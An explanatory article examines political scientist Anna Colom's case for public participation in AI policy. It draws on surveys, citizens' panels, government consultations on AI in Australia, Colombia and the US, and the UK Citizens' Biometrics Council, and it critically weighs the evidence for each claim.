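# Anna Colom's arguments for public voice in AI policy and regulation

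## Who Anna Colom is and what she has published on AI

Anna Colom is a political and social scientist who works on democracy, data and artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that people affected by AI should help decide how governments and companies use and regulate it, and that asking for their views without letting those views influence decisions does harm. She wrote much of her work on the subject with co-authors, and some of it appeared while she worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute with its own position on public participation.

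*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) uses "the public" to mean citizens and residents, as distinct from companies, policy professionals and civil society organisations. The plural verb in "the public think" is meant as a reminder that the word covers many publics with unequal power and different experiences of technology. Governments have involved the public in policy for decades in fields such as city planning, but seldom for AI, and Colom's work is largely about that gap.

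### Career

Colom came to AI from research on media and development. According to *Anna Colom*, a mySociety biography from her time as a doctoral student, she had been a Senior Research Manager at BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity. She designed and ran studies there to inform and evaluate communication and media programmes, including in Africa. She then did a doctorate in politics and international studies at The Open University, a British distance-learning university.

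Her thesis, *Citizenship Capabilities and Instant Messaging in Western Kenya* (2023), written under the name Anna Colom Miras, examines the role of WhatsApp in how citizens engage with public life. It combines critical citizenship studies with the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a society by what people are able to do and be, not only by the resources or formal rights they hold. On this view, a right to take part in politics is worth little to someone who lacks the phone, schooling or social standing to use it.

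The fieldwork produced mixed findings. In a later summary for a Kenyan youth organisation, *How can civic engagement better support young people in claiming and enacting citizenship*, Colom reports that messaging in small groups helped young people exercise the forms of citizenship they valued. But she adds that the same tools can further exclude some people when organisers ignore differences of gender, education, class and location. In her later texts on AI, she examines public participation in much the same way, asking who is able to take part and who is left out.

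Colom was Public Participation and Research Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute is an independent research body established in 2018, with offices in London and Brussels, according to European AI Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*. It studies how data and AI can work "for people and society" and holds that their benefits should be fairly distributed. Its participation team runs surveys, interviews and public deliberations, and the institute's unsigned page *Public Participation & Research* commits it to partnering with decision-makers who will respond to the results. Colom also sat on a task force at the Partnership on AI, a US-based non-profit. The task force drew up guidelines for companies on involving people in the design of AI products.

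By October 2024 she had moved to The Data Tank as Senior Policy Lead. 4YFN's *Anna Colom*, a speaker biography, describes The Data Tank as a Brussels-based non-profit that promotes the reuse of data to improve policies, services and people's lives. A large part of its work concerns data stewards, the people inside an organisation who look after its data and arrange for others to use it responsibly. This work connects to her earlier work through what she calls a "social license", meaning some form of collective consent or public participation behind the use of data, beyond whether a licence permits it. She is also a visiting scholar at The Open University, and her Tech Policy Press contributor biography lists both posts.

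### Texts and talks on AI

Her longest publication on AI is an evidence review she wrote with Octavia Field Reid and Roshni Modhvadia, which the institute published on 26 October 2023. (Field Reid is named as Octavia Reeve in its acknowledgements and on some of her other work.) The review covers what existing research shows about people's views on AI and which methods policymakers can use to involve the public in decisions. Colom and her co-authors conclude that people hold nuanced views and want both regulation and a meaningful say.

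It is a rapid review, and the authors do not claim it is systematic. They found studies through keyword searches, their own institute's research and professional networks, then screened them for quality. The review covers 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six studies based on interviews or focus groups and one piece of peer research. Most come from the UK, with others mainly from English-speaking countries, and nearly all date from 2018 or later. The authors suggest that the smaller number of deliberative studies may point to a need for more of them, but this inference is weak because surveys are cheaper to run and would outnumber deliberations whatever the need. The review draws repeatedly on the institute's own projects, and as well as summarising evidence, it argues for a principle the institute already held, that decisions about AI lack legitimacy without the people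 most affected.

In early 2024 the institute followed it with a blog post, *Meaningful public participation and AI*. James (2024), in a catalogue entry of the same name, describes the post as making a case for public engagement, summarising research on involvement and advising on how to involve people meaningfully. A second entry, We Count's *Meaningful Public Participation and AI*, lists it as the first in a series on participation in policymaking around the world. Neither catalogue names an author, so the post is best read as the institute's view rather than Colom's own.

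Colom spoke for herself in a September 2024 keynote, *From hype to responsibility: who decides what matters in data and AI?* She gave it at Heart of Clojure, a conference for users of the Clojure programming language. Clojure's events calendar lists the conference in Leuven, Belgium, on 18 and 19 September. Colom, a social scientist, had not heard of the language before she was invited. The organisers wanted a critical speaker from outside the field, and a former director of the Ada Lovelace Institute put them in touch with her.

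About three weeks later, the hosts of the Clojure podcast defn, who had been in the audience, interviewed her for the episode *Anna Colom*, in which she outlined the talk. She had told the programmers that they could no longer treat their work as a narrow technical problem, because the data and variables that go into an algorithm can decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a mortgage. Her cases included harm from automated decisions in social services in the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. She also listed wider risks, including the concentration of power, the water and energy that data centres use, discrimination, and the dominance of a few countries and languages in the data. She spent the second half on remedies: regulation, auditing at every stage of a system's life, and public participation, starting with the question of which problem a technology should solve.

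When the hosts asked about benefits, Colom was most hopeful about narrow models that learn from data of known origin and quality. Her example was the work on predicting protein structures that had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the week before. She was much less hopeful about large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, because she thought people could not trust their answers. Those models have improved greatly since October 2024, but her argument about who should decide does not depend on their being poor, and arguably matters more if they are good.

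Colom co-wrote two more articles in 2025. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, published on 2 October, Davies and Colom (2025) argue that the United Nations' new forum on AI governance will risk irrelevance unless citizens' voices are central to it. Tim Davies is director of research and practice at Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have a say over data and AI. *Beyond Digital Sovereignty*, written with Marta Poblet, discusses digital sovereignty, the control that a state or region has over the data and technology it depends on.

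### The Bletchley summit and the "deliberative wave"

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the 2023 review only days before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and on how countries could act together to reduce their risks. Field Reid and colleagues quote the government's announcement, which invited "international governments, leading AI companies and experts in research" but did not mention the public. The Institute later explained that it had published the review in response to limited engagement with civil society and public views before the summit. The review came too late to change the agenda, but Field Reid and colleagues offered it to policymakers for use at the summit "and afterwards".

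Other organisations tried to widen the discussion from outside the summit. The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere in the UK in October and November 2023, brought together industry, academics and civil society and covered subjects beyond frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data helped edit the report on the events. Davies also led the development of a People's Panel on AI, which ran alongside the summit.

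These efforts drew on a broader movement to use citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, in which ordinary people study a policy question and propose answers. Public authorities in many countries have experimented with them over roughly the past two decades. Researchers and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, call their spread the "deliberative wave". Ireland has changed policy after such processes, and the London borough of Newham has a permanent citizens' assembly.

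The wave metaphor slightly overstates the progress made. Reeve, in *Bringing the public into AI policy decision making*, writes that the wave has "ebbed and flowed" for 20 years without making public involvement a regular part of government. She does see signs that public involvement is reaching British technology policy. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took account of evidence from a citizens' council when it wrote guidance on biometric data, and a government department commissioned a public dialogue on its digital identity scheme.

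### How a deliberative mini-public works

Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are both deliberative mini-publics. Colom described a mini-public to defn's hosts as a randomly selected group, representative of a society, whose members learn about a topic, deliberate and make recommendations. The details vary with the budget and the question, but the steps usually follow that order.

1. **Selection.** Organisers recruit by lottery. Typically they send invitations to people or households at random, then draw from those who accept a group that resembles the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and place of residence. The second draw matters because the people who answer such invitations are not a cross-section of those who receive them.

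2. **Evidence.** Members receive balanced information and hear from experts who disagree with each other, often along with people who have direct experience of the issue. They can put questions to them. This stage assumes no prior knowledge, which is part of the answer to the complaint that AI is too technical for the public.

3. **Discussion.** Members work through the arguments together, usually in small groups with a facilitator who keeps the most confident speakers from taking over. They have to give reasons and listen to people whose circumstances differ from their own.

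4. **Recommendations.** The group agrees on proposals and hands them to whoever commissioned the process. Nothing in the method obliges that body to act on them.

From 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the UK public to consider what is acceptable in the use of biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. The members produced 30 recommendations for policy, regulation and technology development. The Information Commissioner's Office used the council's evidence.

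An opinion survey on the same subject would instead put fixed questions, mostly with fixed answers, to a large sample, and each person would respond alone with whatever they already knew. Field Reid and colleagues value surveys for showing how widely people hold a view and how it changes over time, but consider them poor at explaining why. Respondents also do not help choose the questions and cannot revise an answer after hearing a good argument.

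A mini-public cannot measure public opinion. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, while a sample of 50 has one of about 14. If 60% of a 50-member jury backed a ban on some use of facial recognition, that vote alone would not show that most of the country agreed. Reeve writes that participatory methods do not aim to be statistically representative. When Colom calls a mini-public "representative", she means that its members reflect the variety of a population. By the end, the members also know far more about the subject than the population does, so their conclusions are evidence of what people might think after study and debate rather than what they think now. Policymakers can have good reasons to want either kind of evidence.

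Surveys and mini-publics also differ in how much power they give participants. Field Reid and colleagues class surveys as consultation, in which officials ask for views but make the decision themselves. They place mini-publics higher on the scale, but only conditionally. A jury may amount to involvement, collaboration or real power, depending on how closely it is tied to the decision and whether its recommendations have consequences, so even a well-designed assembly would achieve little if nobody responded to its report.

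Colom therefore has to explain in her work on AI why the public should have a say in decisions that elected governments and technical experts already make. She also has to explain what gives the public real influence, and who is left out of both the decisions and the research meant to represent the public's views.

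## The case for giving the public a say in decisions about AI

Colom makes her case for public participation across a keynote, an interview and a co-written review, but she does not set it out as a formal argument in any of them. The reconstruction below draws on her interview with defn and the review by Field Reid and colleagues.

1. People design, apply and evaluate AI systems, so the systems are not neutral.
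2. These systems shape decisions on benefits, jobs and loans, and bad decisions do serious harm.
3. People hold distinct views on different uses of AI, and they want a say.
4. Given time and information, ordinary people can judge these questions well.

Conclusion: decisions about AI are legitimate and trustworthy only if the people they affect help to make them.

Colom argues for more than the Ada Lovelace Institute's founding principle, which requires only the views and experiences of the people most affected. Officials could meet that requirement by running a survey and then deciding alone. Colom told defn's hosts that a survey or consultation is not enough, because people want to be part of the decision.

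### Human choices in automated decisions

Colom argues that AI systems are not neutral because someone chose what to measure, which data to use and which mistakes to tolerate, and other choices would have helped or harmed other people. A system can lack neutrality in this sense and still be fair.

Colom's examples from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia mention subsidies and childcare benefits but don't name the schemes. Two well-known scandals fit her description. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk model counted foreign nationality as a warning sign. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and averaged it across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars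 every fortnight. The government would then demand repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions has used algorithms to select benefit claims for fraud checks.

Robodebt supports Colom's point about human choices, since much of the harm came from one false assumption. But the calculation was simple averaging, which few people would call AI. Her argument concerns automated decisions in general, however advanced the technology is.

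On lending, she cited new research in which AI systems recommended higher mortgage rates for Black applicants. Cases like these show that serious harm can happen, but not how common it is or whether the officials and bank staff who used to make such decisions were any fairer.

### What people think about AI

The 30 studies in the 2023 review, most of them British, agree that people tend to welcome AI in science, early diagnosis and routine tasks but are uneasy when it replaces human judgement in hiring, lending, welfare or care. They are uneasy partly because they expect AI to overlook their individual circumstances. Field Reid and colleagues also report that people want explanations of automated decisions, a way to appeal and an independent regulator with the power to punish, and that they trust researchers more than private companies.

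Much of the detail comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers asked about 17 specific uses instead of "AI" as a whole, and let people report benefits and concerns separately. Most people saw 11 of the 17 uses as beneficial, but 64% worried that employers would rely too heavily on AI rather than professional judgement when recruiting. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human.

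Those 2023 figures describe opinion before most people had used a chatbot, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began. The researchers surveyed 3,513 adults across the UK for a second wave in October and November 2024. The results appeared in March 2025 in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*

| Share of adults who | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
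| would be more comfortable with laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| would be more comfortable with appeal procedures | 59% | 65% |
| see AI that assesses cancer risk as beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| are concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| are concerned about AI that assesses welfare eligibility | 44% | 59% |
| had heard of AI that assesses welfare eligibility | 19% | 18% |

Concern rose for all six uses that appear in both waves, while views of the benefits stayed roughly stable. The researchers treat the changes as indicative only, because they surveyed different people each time, added Northern Ireland in the second wave and recruited extra respondents from some groups. They did weight the results to match the population.

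The answers support the claim that people hold distinct views. In the second wave, 44% thought that AI would be less likely than bank staff to discriminate in loan decisions, yet 59% worried that it would not account for differences between individuals, and a person can consistently hold both opinions. The demand for regulation is a little less certain than the headline figure suggests, because the question was about comfort, and a person can find laws reassuring without thinking new ones are necessary.

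People's answers also depend on how researchers frame the choice. In the 2023 survey, only 10% put the accuracy of an AI decision above an explanation of it. But the review lists a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues titled *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*.

The evidence that people want a say is weaker. Field Reid and colleagues take it from people who had joined deliberations or in-depth research. Members of a public dialogue on health data wanted patients' experience to count in decisions. A citizens' jury on the use of data in pandemics wanted members of the public on regulatory bodies, and children aged 7 to 11 in Scotland wanted developers to consult them about systems built with their data. People who spend several days deliberating probably care more about taking part than people who ignore the invitation, and balancing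 a panel by age and ethnicity does not correct for that.

The second wave of the survey comes closer to testing the claim on the general population, and the result fits Colom's argument poorly. When the researchers asked who should be responsible for making sure that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it. Only 30% of people in England, and 32% in both Scotland and Wales, chose an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement. (The figure for Northern Ireland was 48%, but only 156 people responded there.) This suggests that most people look first to professionals, but it does not refute Colom, because a regulator can have citizens on its board and people may want a say in the rules without wanting to enforce them.

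In the same survey, 50% said current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% said they did. People who feel unrepresented may want to take part in the decisions, or they may just want better politicians.

This evidence is also not fully independent. Three of the five projects that the review describes to show that people want involvement were the Ada Lovelace Institute's own, and the institute was already committed to that conclusion. The Ada–Turing survey is not wholly separate from Colom either. Modhvadia, Sippy and colleagues name her in the acknowledgements of *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides on both waves of the survey.

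This is a minor worry for the findings on attitudes. Both waves drew on panels recruited at random, and the researchers published their data and code for others to check. Organisations with other interests have found much the same. The Tony Blair Institute, which favours faster adoption, reports in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that British adults see AI as both a risk and an opportunity. But Field Reid and colleagues describe no comparable survey, from any organisation, to support the claim that people want a share in decisions.

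### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI, which Connected by Data ran during the Bletchley summit in November 2023, is the best-documented British test of whether ordinary people can judge AI policy. The Sortition Foundation, which organises lotteries for such panels, selected members at random to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. HVM, the company that facilitated the discussions, said in its announcement, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*, that the panel would have 12 members, and 11 took part. They included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

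Over four days the members attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream, and they met daily to discuss what they had learned. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, report that most members began the week afraid of AI. They became more hopeful as they found out what the tools could not do. ChatGPT, for example, could not tell them that day's weather, because its training data stopped at an earlier date. (Many chatbots can now look such things up.)

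On the last day the panel presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out:

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south
- a system of governance in the UK with citizens at its heart
- efforts to raise awareness of AI across society
- training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation, in which the panel would keep a role
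- a shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs
- transparency from everyone involved

The members explained the last of these by comparing it to an aircraft's flight recorder. Companies would record how a model behaved and could protect their intellectual property, but would have to share the record when something went wrong. This is a workable idea for dealing with a real conflict between commercial secrecy and accountability, and most of the people who proposed it had known little about AI on the Monday. Other recommendations are so general that few people would oppose them.

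The members also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. They were glad that governments had recognised the importance of AI safety, but wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists and the harm that social media already does. They asked for practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Their priorities included concerns from both sides of the debate over present harms and future dangers.

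Connected by Data concludes that the panel demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of such reviews. The claim about feasibility is fair, but utility and value are harder to establish from an account by the organisers, who campaign for this kind of participation and had support from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Nobody compared the panel's advice with that of a similar group of officials, or of citizens who had not spent the week learning. The organisers had also asked members to imagine how the public might be involved in future decisions about AI, and unsurprisingly, several recommendations call for such involvement. The AI Fringe report acknowledges that members disagreed on some points and that no one group can speak for the whole public.

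A separate project in Greater Manchester gave citizens a narrower task. Manchester Metropolitan University trained nine local people for two days in data, AI and ethics. Over four sessions, businesses and researchers then pitched products or ideas to them and took their questions. Questioning a particular product probably tests people's judgement better than asking them for general principles, because good intentions are less likely to be enough.

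### Is AI too complex for the public?

Colom told defn that some people respond to the idea of participation by saying that the public do not know enough and that AI is too complex to explain. The worry has some basis, since only 13% of people in a 2022 government survey cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute said they could fully explain AI. Colom replies that deliberative democracy has now produced enough evidence that mini-publics can make sensible recommendations.

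Margaret Colling, a member of the People's Panel, had not expected to form a coherent opinion on a subject as technical as AI. In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, she says the public can form opinions on anything in their daily lives "if given the relevant information".

The reply is strongest where the facts are fairly clear and the dispute is about values. Suppose a government checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, its software flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 5,000 honest ones. On a lenient setting, it flags 500 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones. Engineers can work out those numbers, but their training does not help them decide whether catching 300 more frauds is worth investigating 4,000 more honest people. Claimants, taxpayers and ministers can all contribute to that decision without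 knowing how the software works.

The case for giving the public a say is weaker where experts disagree about the facts, such as how likely a future model is to escape human control. A panel that hears both sides for an hour may end up trusting the better speaker. So may most ministers, who are seldom trained in computer science. If a lack of technical knowledge disqualified people from deciding, it would disqualify most of the politicians who decide now. But unlike a panel, ministers have permanent staff and more than four days to consider the question.

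Ignorance alone does not explain public concern about AI. In the survey's second wave, people with degrees were less likely than others to think the benefits of most uses outweighed the concerns. Yet people who had already heard of a use were mostly more positive about it, and the People's Panel became more hopeful as it learned more. Informed people's views do not all shift the same way, so neither campaigners nor companies can count on a well-informed public to agree with them.

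### From wanting a say to having a right to one

People could want a say and use it well without anyone owing them one, so the argument also needs the premise that people should share in decisions that affect them. Democratic theorists call this the all-affected principle, but it is too broad as a general rule. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which a woman choosing between several suitors affects all of their lives, but none of them has a right to vote on her choice.

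A government that uses welfare algorithms is exercising power over people who cannot go to another provider. The designers also make value judgements on the public's behalf, such as how many honest claimants to investigate. These two facts support Colom's conclusion more strongly than any survey of what people want, and they would hold even if most people were indifferent. They give less support to a public say over a company's photo-editing app. A bank that uses AI to assess mortgages falls in between, because customers can go to another lender, but that lender may use similar software.

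Tennison and Davies argue more broadly that the people a technology affects, rather than the companies that sell or install it, should have the authority to make ethical decisions about its use.

The "only if" in the conclusion is also too strong. Field Reid and colleagues mention medicines, air travel and food as areas where safety rules help the public trust complex systems. That trust depends largely on testing, inspection and accident investigations, and passengers rarely help write the rules for aircraft. Courts and appeals can also make a decision more legitimate.

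Participation can give officials knowledge they lack. Almost anyone with irregular work could have told Robodebt's designers what was wrong with averaging a year's income. Tennison and Davies draw a similar lesson from Horizon, the faulty accounting software that the British Post Office relied on for evidence when it prosecuted hundreds of its own branch managers. Horizon did not use AI, but the managers knew something was wrong long before the Post Office admitted it. A more defensible conclusion is that participation makes decisions about AI more legitimate and trustworthy, especially when a government uses AI to judge people.

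### Do elected governments already represent the public?

In the defn interview, Colom argues that representative democracy is only one kind of democracy and is no longer good enough. This is her reply to the objection that ministers who answer to a parliament can claim a mandate that 11 people chosen by lottery do not have. She says that politicians who face an election every four or five years avoid radical policies that are hard to explain, that industries lobby them, and that today's problems are too complex and interlinked for party politics. Her example is climate policy, where meeting emissions targets may mean unpopular changes to how people move around a city.

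Short electoral cycles explain less about AI policy than about climate policy, because regulating AI is popular. According to NatCen, which ran the fieldwork for the survey's second wave, around 7 in 10 people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, a view held widely across political orientations. A government seeking votes would have had reason to act, yet by March 2025 British ministers had repeatedly delayed a consultation on AI legislation. Lobbying and hopes for economic growth may be part of the reason. Panel members chosen by lottery have no seat to defend or campaign to fund, which gives them some protection from lobbyists. But companies can still lobby the ministers who receive the panel's report, and whoever picks the expert speakers can bias the evidence.

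The survey suggests a better reply than any of Colom's three. Only 18% of UK adults had heard that AI can be used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and an election can hardly give a government a mandate for something most voters do not know about. Voters also choose between whole programmes and cannot vote on a single algorithm. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later and he led the next government.

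Elections can also leave a minority's concerns unanswered. In the second wave, 91% of people saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial and 39% were concerned about it, compared with 57% of Black respondents. A party could win comfortably on a promise to expand police use of facial recognition without addressing those concerns.

These arguments support adding public participation to representative government, not replacing it. Voters can remove a minister but not a randomly selected panel, so an elected politician should still be accountable for the final decision. Colom does not propose abolishing parliaments, and the People's Panel wanted citizens to work with government. The UK still falls short of even that. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the conference covered by Computer Weekly that she knew of no consultation process that would give citizens meaningful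 engagement on science and technology.

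## Token consultation and participation that affects decisions

To answer how much of a say the public should have, Field Reid and colleagues use a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public participation exercises. The levels range from telling people about a decision to letting them make it.

| Level | What the decision-maker does | Methods the 2023 review places there |
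|---|---|---|
| Inform | gives the public balanced and objective information | none |
| Consult | asks for feedback on an analysis, a set of options or a decision | surveys, interviews, focus groups |
| Involve | works with the public throughout, so that their concerns are reflected in the options | mini-publics and co-designed research, depending on their influence |
| Collaborate | shares each part of the decision, including the choice of a preferred solution | the same |
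| Empower | leaves the final decision to the public and carries it out | the same |

In co-designed research, participants help choose the problem and how to study it. The level of participation, as in a citizens' jury, depends on how much influence participants have.

Suppose a local council asks 50 residents to study software that flags suspicious benefit claims. If the council has already signed the contract and promises nothing, it has only consulted them. If it asks them before it writes the tender and lets them help draw up the options, they have collaborated, even though the people and the method are the same. Organisers therefore cannot promise participants any level of participation above consultation unless the decision-maker has made a commitment first.

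Even for consultation, IAP2 expects the decision-maker to report back on how people's input influenced the result, so consultation is not automatically a sham. Sherry Arnstein's older "Ladder of Citizen Participation" is harsher. Groves (2023) explains in *Going public* that Arnstein treated one-way flows of information as manipulation or tokenism and put citizen control on the top rung. Colom and her co-authors are closer to IAP2, since they see a proper use for surveys and object mainly when officials present consultation as something more.

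### The case against tick-box exercises

Field Reid and colleagues warn against using participation to show that officials have asked the public, or to approve a decision that has "already been substantially made". They call this "participation washing", a term they borrow from an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute report.

Public comments on a draft policy can change the details but seldom the direction, because by then the department has usually defined the problem, ruled out some options and perhaps chosen a supplier. The review cites the Global Science Partnership, which ran climate policy pilots in several countries and found that policy worked better when citizens joined officials and experts early than when they commented on drafts. Officials also don't have to reply, so participants who hear nothing back cannot tell whether officials considered and rejected their advice or never read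 it.

As an extreme example, Colom told defn's hosts that some governments collect social media posts and then claim to know what the public wants. She called this the opposite of public participation. The people who wrote the posts did not know they were being consulted.

Her claim that empty consultation is harmful, not just useless, needs more evidence than the review offers. The closest evidence is a set of interviews about the British government's contact-tracing apps, in which people attributed their mistrust partly to feeling that ministers had ignored citizens and experts. This suggests that being ignored damages trust, but it doesn't show that people would have trusted the government more if it had never asked. The argument from legitimacy is stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A minister who cites a token exercise as public support misleads everyone else about what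 the public has approved.

### Three governments ask for comments on AI

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI. They listed and classified the respondents and looked at how each government publicised its call, what background material it provided and whether it could show that it had used the comments. They then placed each country on the IAP2 spectrum, adding two steps after "consult": acknowledging comments and being responsive to them.

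| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | responsible AI | AI models with openly available weights | a roadmap for ethical AI |
| Comment period | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Residents per response (rough) | 50,000 | 1 million | 700,000 |

The Colombian case closely fits the critique of tokenism. The science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the call for comments and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers by email that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes that came from the public. More than half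 of the respondents were academics.

In the United States, the agency in charge asked 9 questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only some of them. Its final report mentioned the request for comments but did not show how the comments affected its conclusions. Aaronson and Moreno call the respondents insiders, which is hard to reconcile with their own count that 74% were individuals and a third of those gave no name.

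Australia did a good deal more. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables, and in January 2024 it published an interim response that matched public concerns to planned measures. The government answered points from named submissions, including one by an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards after respondents had asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none really changed policy. They don't say how much change would have earned the label, and the Australian evidence supports a milder verdict of partial response. (They suggest that the Robodebt inquiry, which reported during the comment period, may have made Australians keener to take part.)

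Low participation matters less than it seems to, because a citizens' jury is smaller than even the Colombian consultation and its advantage comes from choosing members by lottery and giving them time to learn. The study shows that governments can invite comments on AI and thank people for them, yet leave almost no evidence that the comments had any effect. It did not measure whether this reduced trust in those governments. Trust may already have been low, since Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

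### Making participation a standing part of government

To avoid this outcome, Field Reid and colleagues want governments to embed participation so that it no longer depends on one official's enthusiasm. They point to models in Belgium, France, Britain and Ireland, which differ in who chooses the subject and who has to respond.

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has the most thorough system, in which politicians cannot keep an awkward subject off the agenda or ignore citizens' recommendations. Since 2019 it has had a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, which chooses subjects and convenes a separate assembly, drawn by lot, to study each one. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

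Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021. Its members can choose a subject and draft a "citizen bill", which goes to the elected city council for a vote. In 2024 the council adopted the first of these bills, on homelessness.

In Newham, residents have voted on what the borough's assembly should discuss, and the elected mayor and cabinet respond to the assembly's recommendations. The council set up this arrangement itself, so a later administration could drop it.

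In Ireland, parliament sets the questions for a citizens' assembly by resolution, and the government undertakes to respond to each recommendation. An assembly's advice on abortion led to a parliamentary committee and then to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban. But when an earlier convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, the government decided against holding a referendum.

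A government with a duty to respond could still reject every recommendation, but it would have to do so in public and give reasons that journalists and opponents could attack. None of these bodies makes the final decision, which in Ireland's referendums was made by the voters.

The models are also hard to copy for AI regulation. Ostbelgien has about 80,000 inhabitants, and a city assembly can discuss parks or housing with the officials who run them, whereas AI rules often come from national regulators or the European Union. Reeve points out that the EU's AI Act makes no definite provision for direct public involvement in its implementation. The Act sets up an advisory forum for companies, civil society and other organised interests, with sub-groups that could include members of the public.

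### The Citizens' Biometrics Council and the regulator

The Citizens' Biometrics Council is a useful test because a regulator went back to it with a draft policy. The council's workshops ran between February and October 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*. Its 50 members included extra people from groups that biometric technology might harm most, such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. The members devised their own central question. Their 30 recommendations, published in March 2021, called for stronger legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the technology.

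The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had not commissioned the council, but its head of technology policy sat on the project's oversight group. In 2022 the ICO and the institute brought council members back to comment on the ICO's plans for guidance on biometric data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Participation & Research* gives the year as 2023, but the institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) lists three online workshops on 1, 10 and 17 November 2022. The detailed dates are more credible, and *Public Participation & Research* probably gives the year the institute published the results by mistake.

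Thirty of the 50 members took part, for a little over five hours in total. Most welcomed the plans and felt the ICO had taken their earlier recommendations seriously. They also doubted it had the "teeth" to stop misuse, and some thought a multimillion-pound fine would be a routine business cost for the largest companies. When organisers asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 chose rules.

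The ICO published its draft guidance on 18 August 2023 and the final version on 23 February 2024. In its summary of the consultation, the ICO reports that it added sections on people's rights over their biometric data and on risks to rights and freedoms, gave more detail on security and clarified several legal definitions. It attributes these changes to 49 consultation responses and does not mention the council. Of those responses, 31 came from employers, suppliers of biometric systems and trade or professional bodies, and only three came from people writing as private individuals.

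Any influence the council had must therefore lie mainly in the draft, where it is harder to trace. The ICO said the members' views had helped it in "framing what the law expects organisations to do". One example in the draft matches members' repeated worry that people would have no real alternative to handing over their data. As the law firm DAC Beachcroft described it, a gym that uses facial recognition at the door must get explicit consent or offer another way in, such as a PIN. This example may reflect the council's influence, but data protection law already requires consent to be freely given. ICO staff had also shown members examples of fair consent during the workshops, so at least some of the ICO's thinking on consent came before the members' comments.

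The council also cannot take credit for the existence of the guidance, because the ICO had already promised in its *Biometrics insight report* to produce it by spring 2023. A companion report came out on 26 October 2022, six days before the first workshop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ICO Biometric Technologies Foresight Report* (2022). The council's original recommendations were public by then and ICO staff had considered them while drafting, but nobody has published a list showing which of the 30 recommendations changed which passage.

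The ICO could do little about the members' largest demands because it cannot pass laws. In the impact assessment for its *Biometric Recognition Guidance* (2024), it compared four options, ranging from doing nothing to writing more detailed guidance for each sector. None was the kind of binding rule that most members preferred. Parliament was considering a data bill that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2023) warned would leave a shortfall in oversight. The institute says that evidence from the council helped to "inform and influence" that bill, but the bill would have moved oversight further from what the members wanted. It lapsed before the 2024 election.

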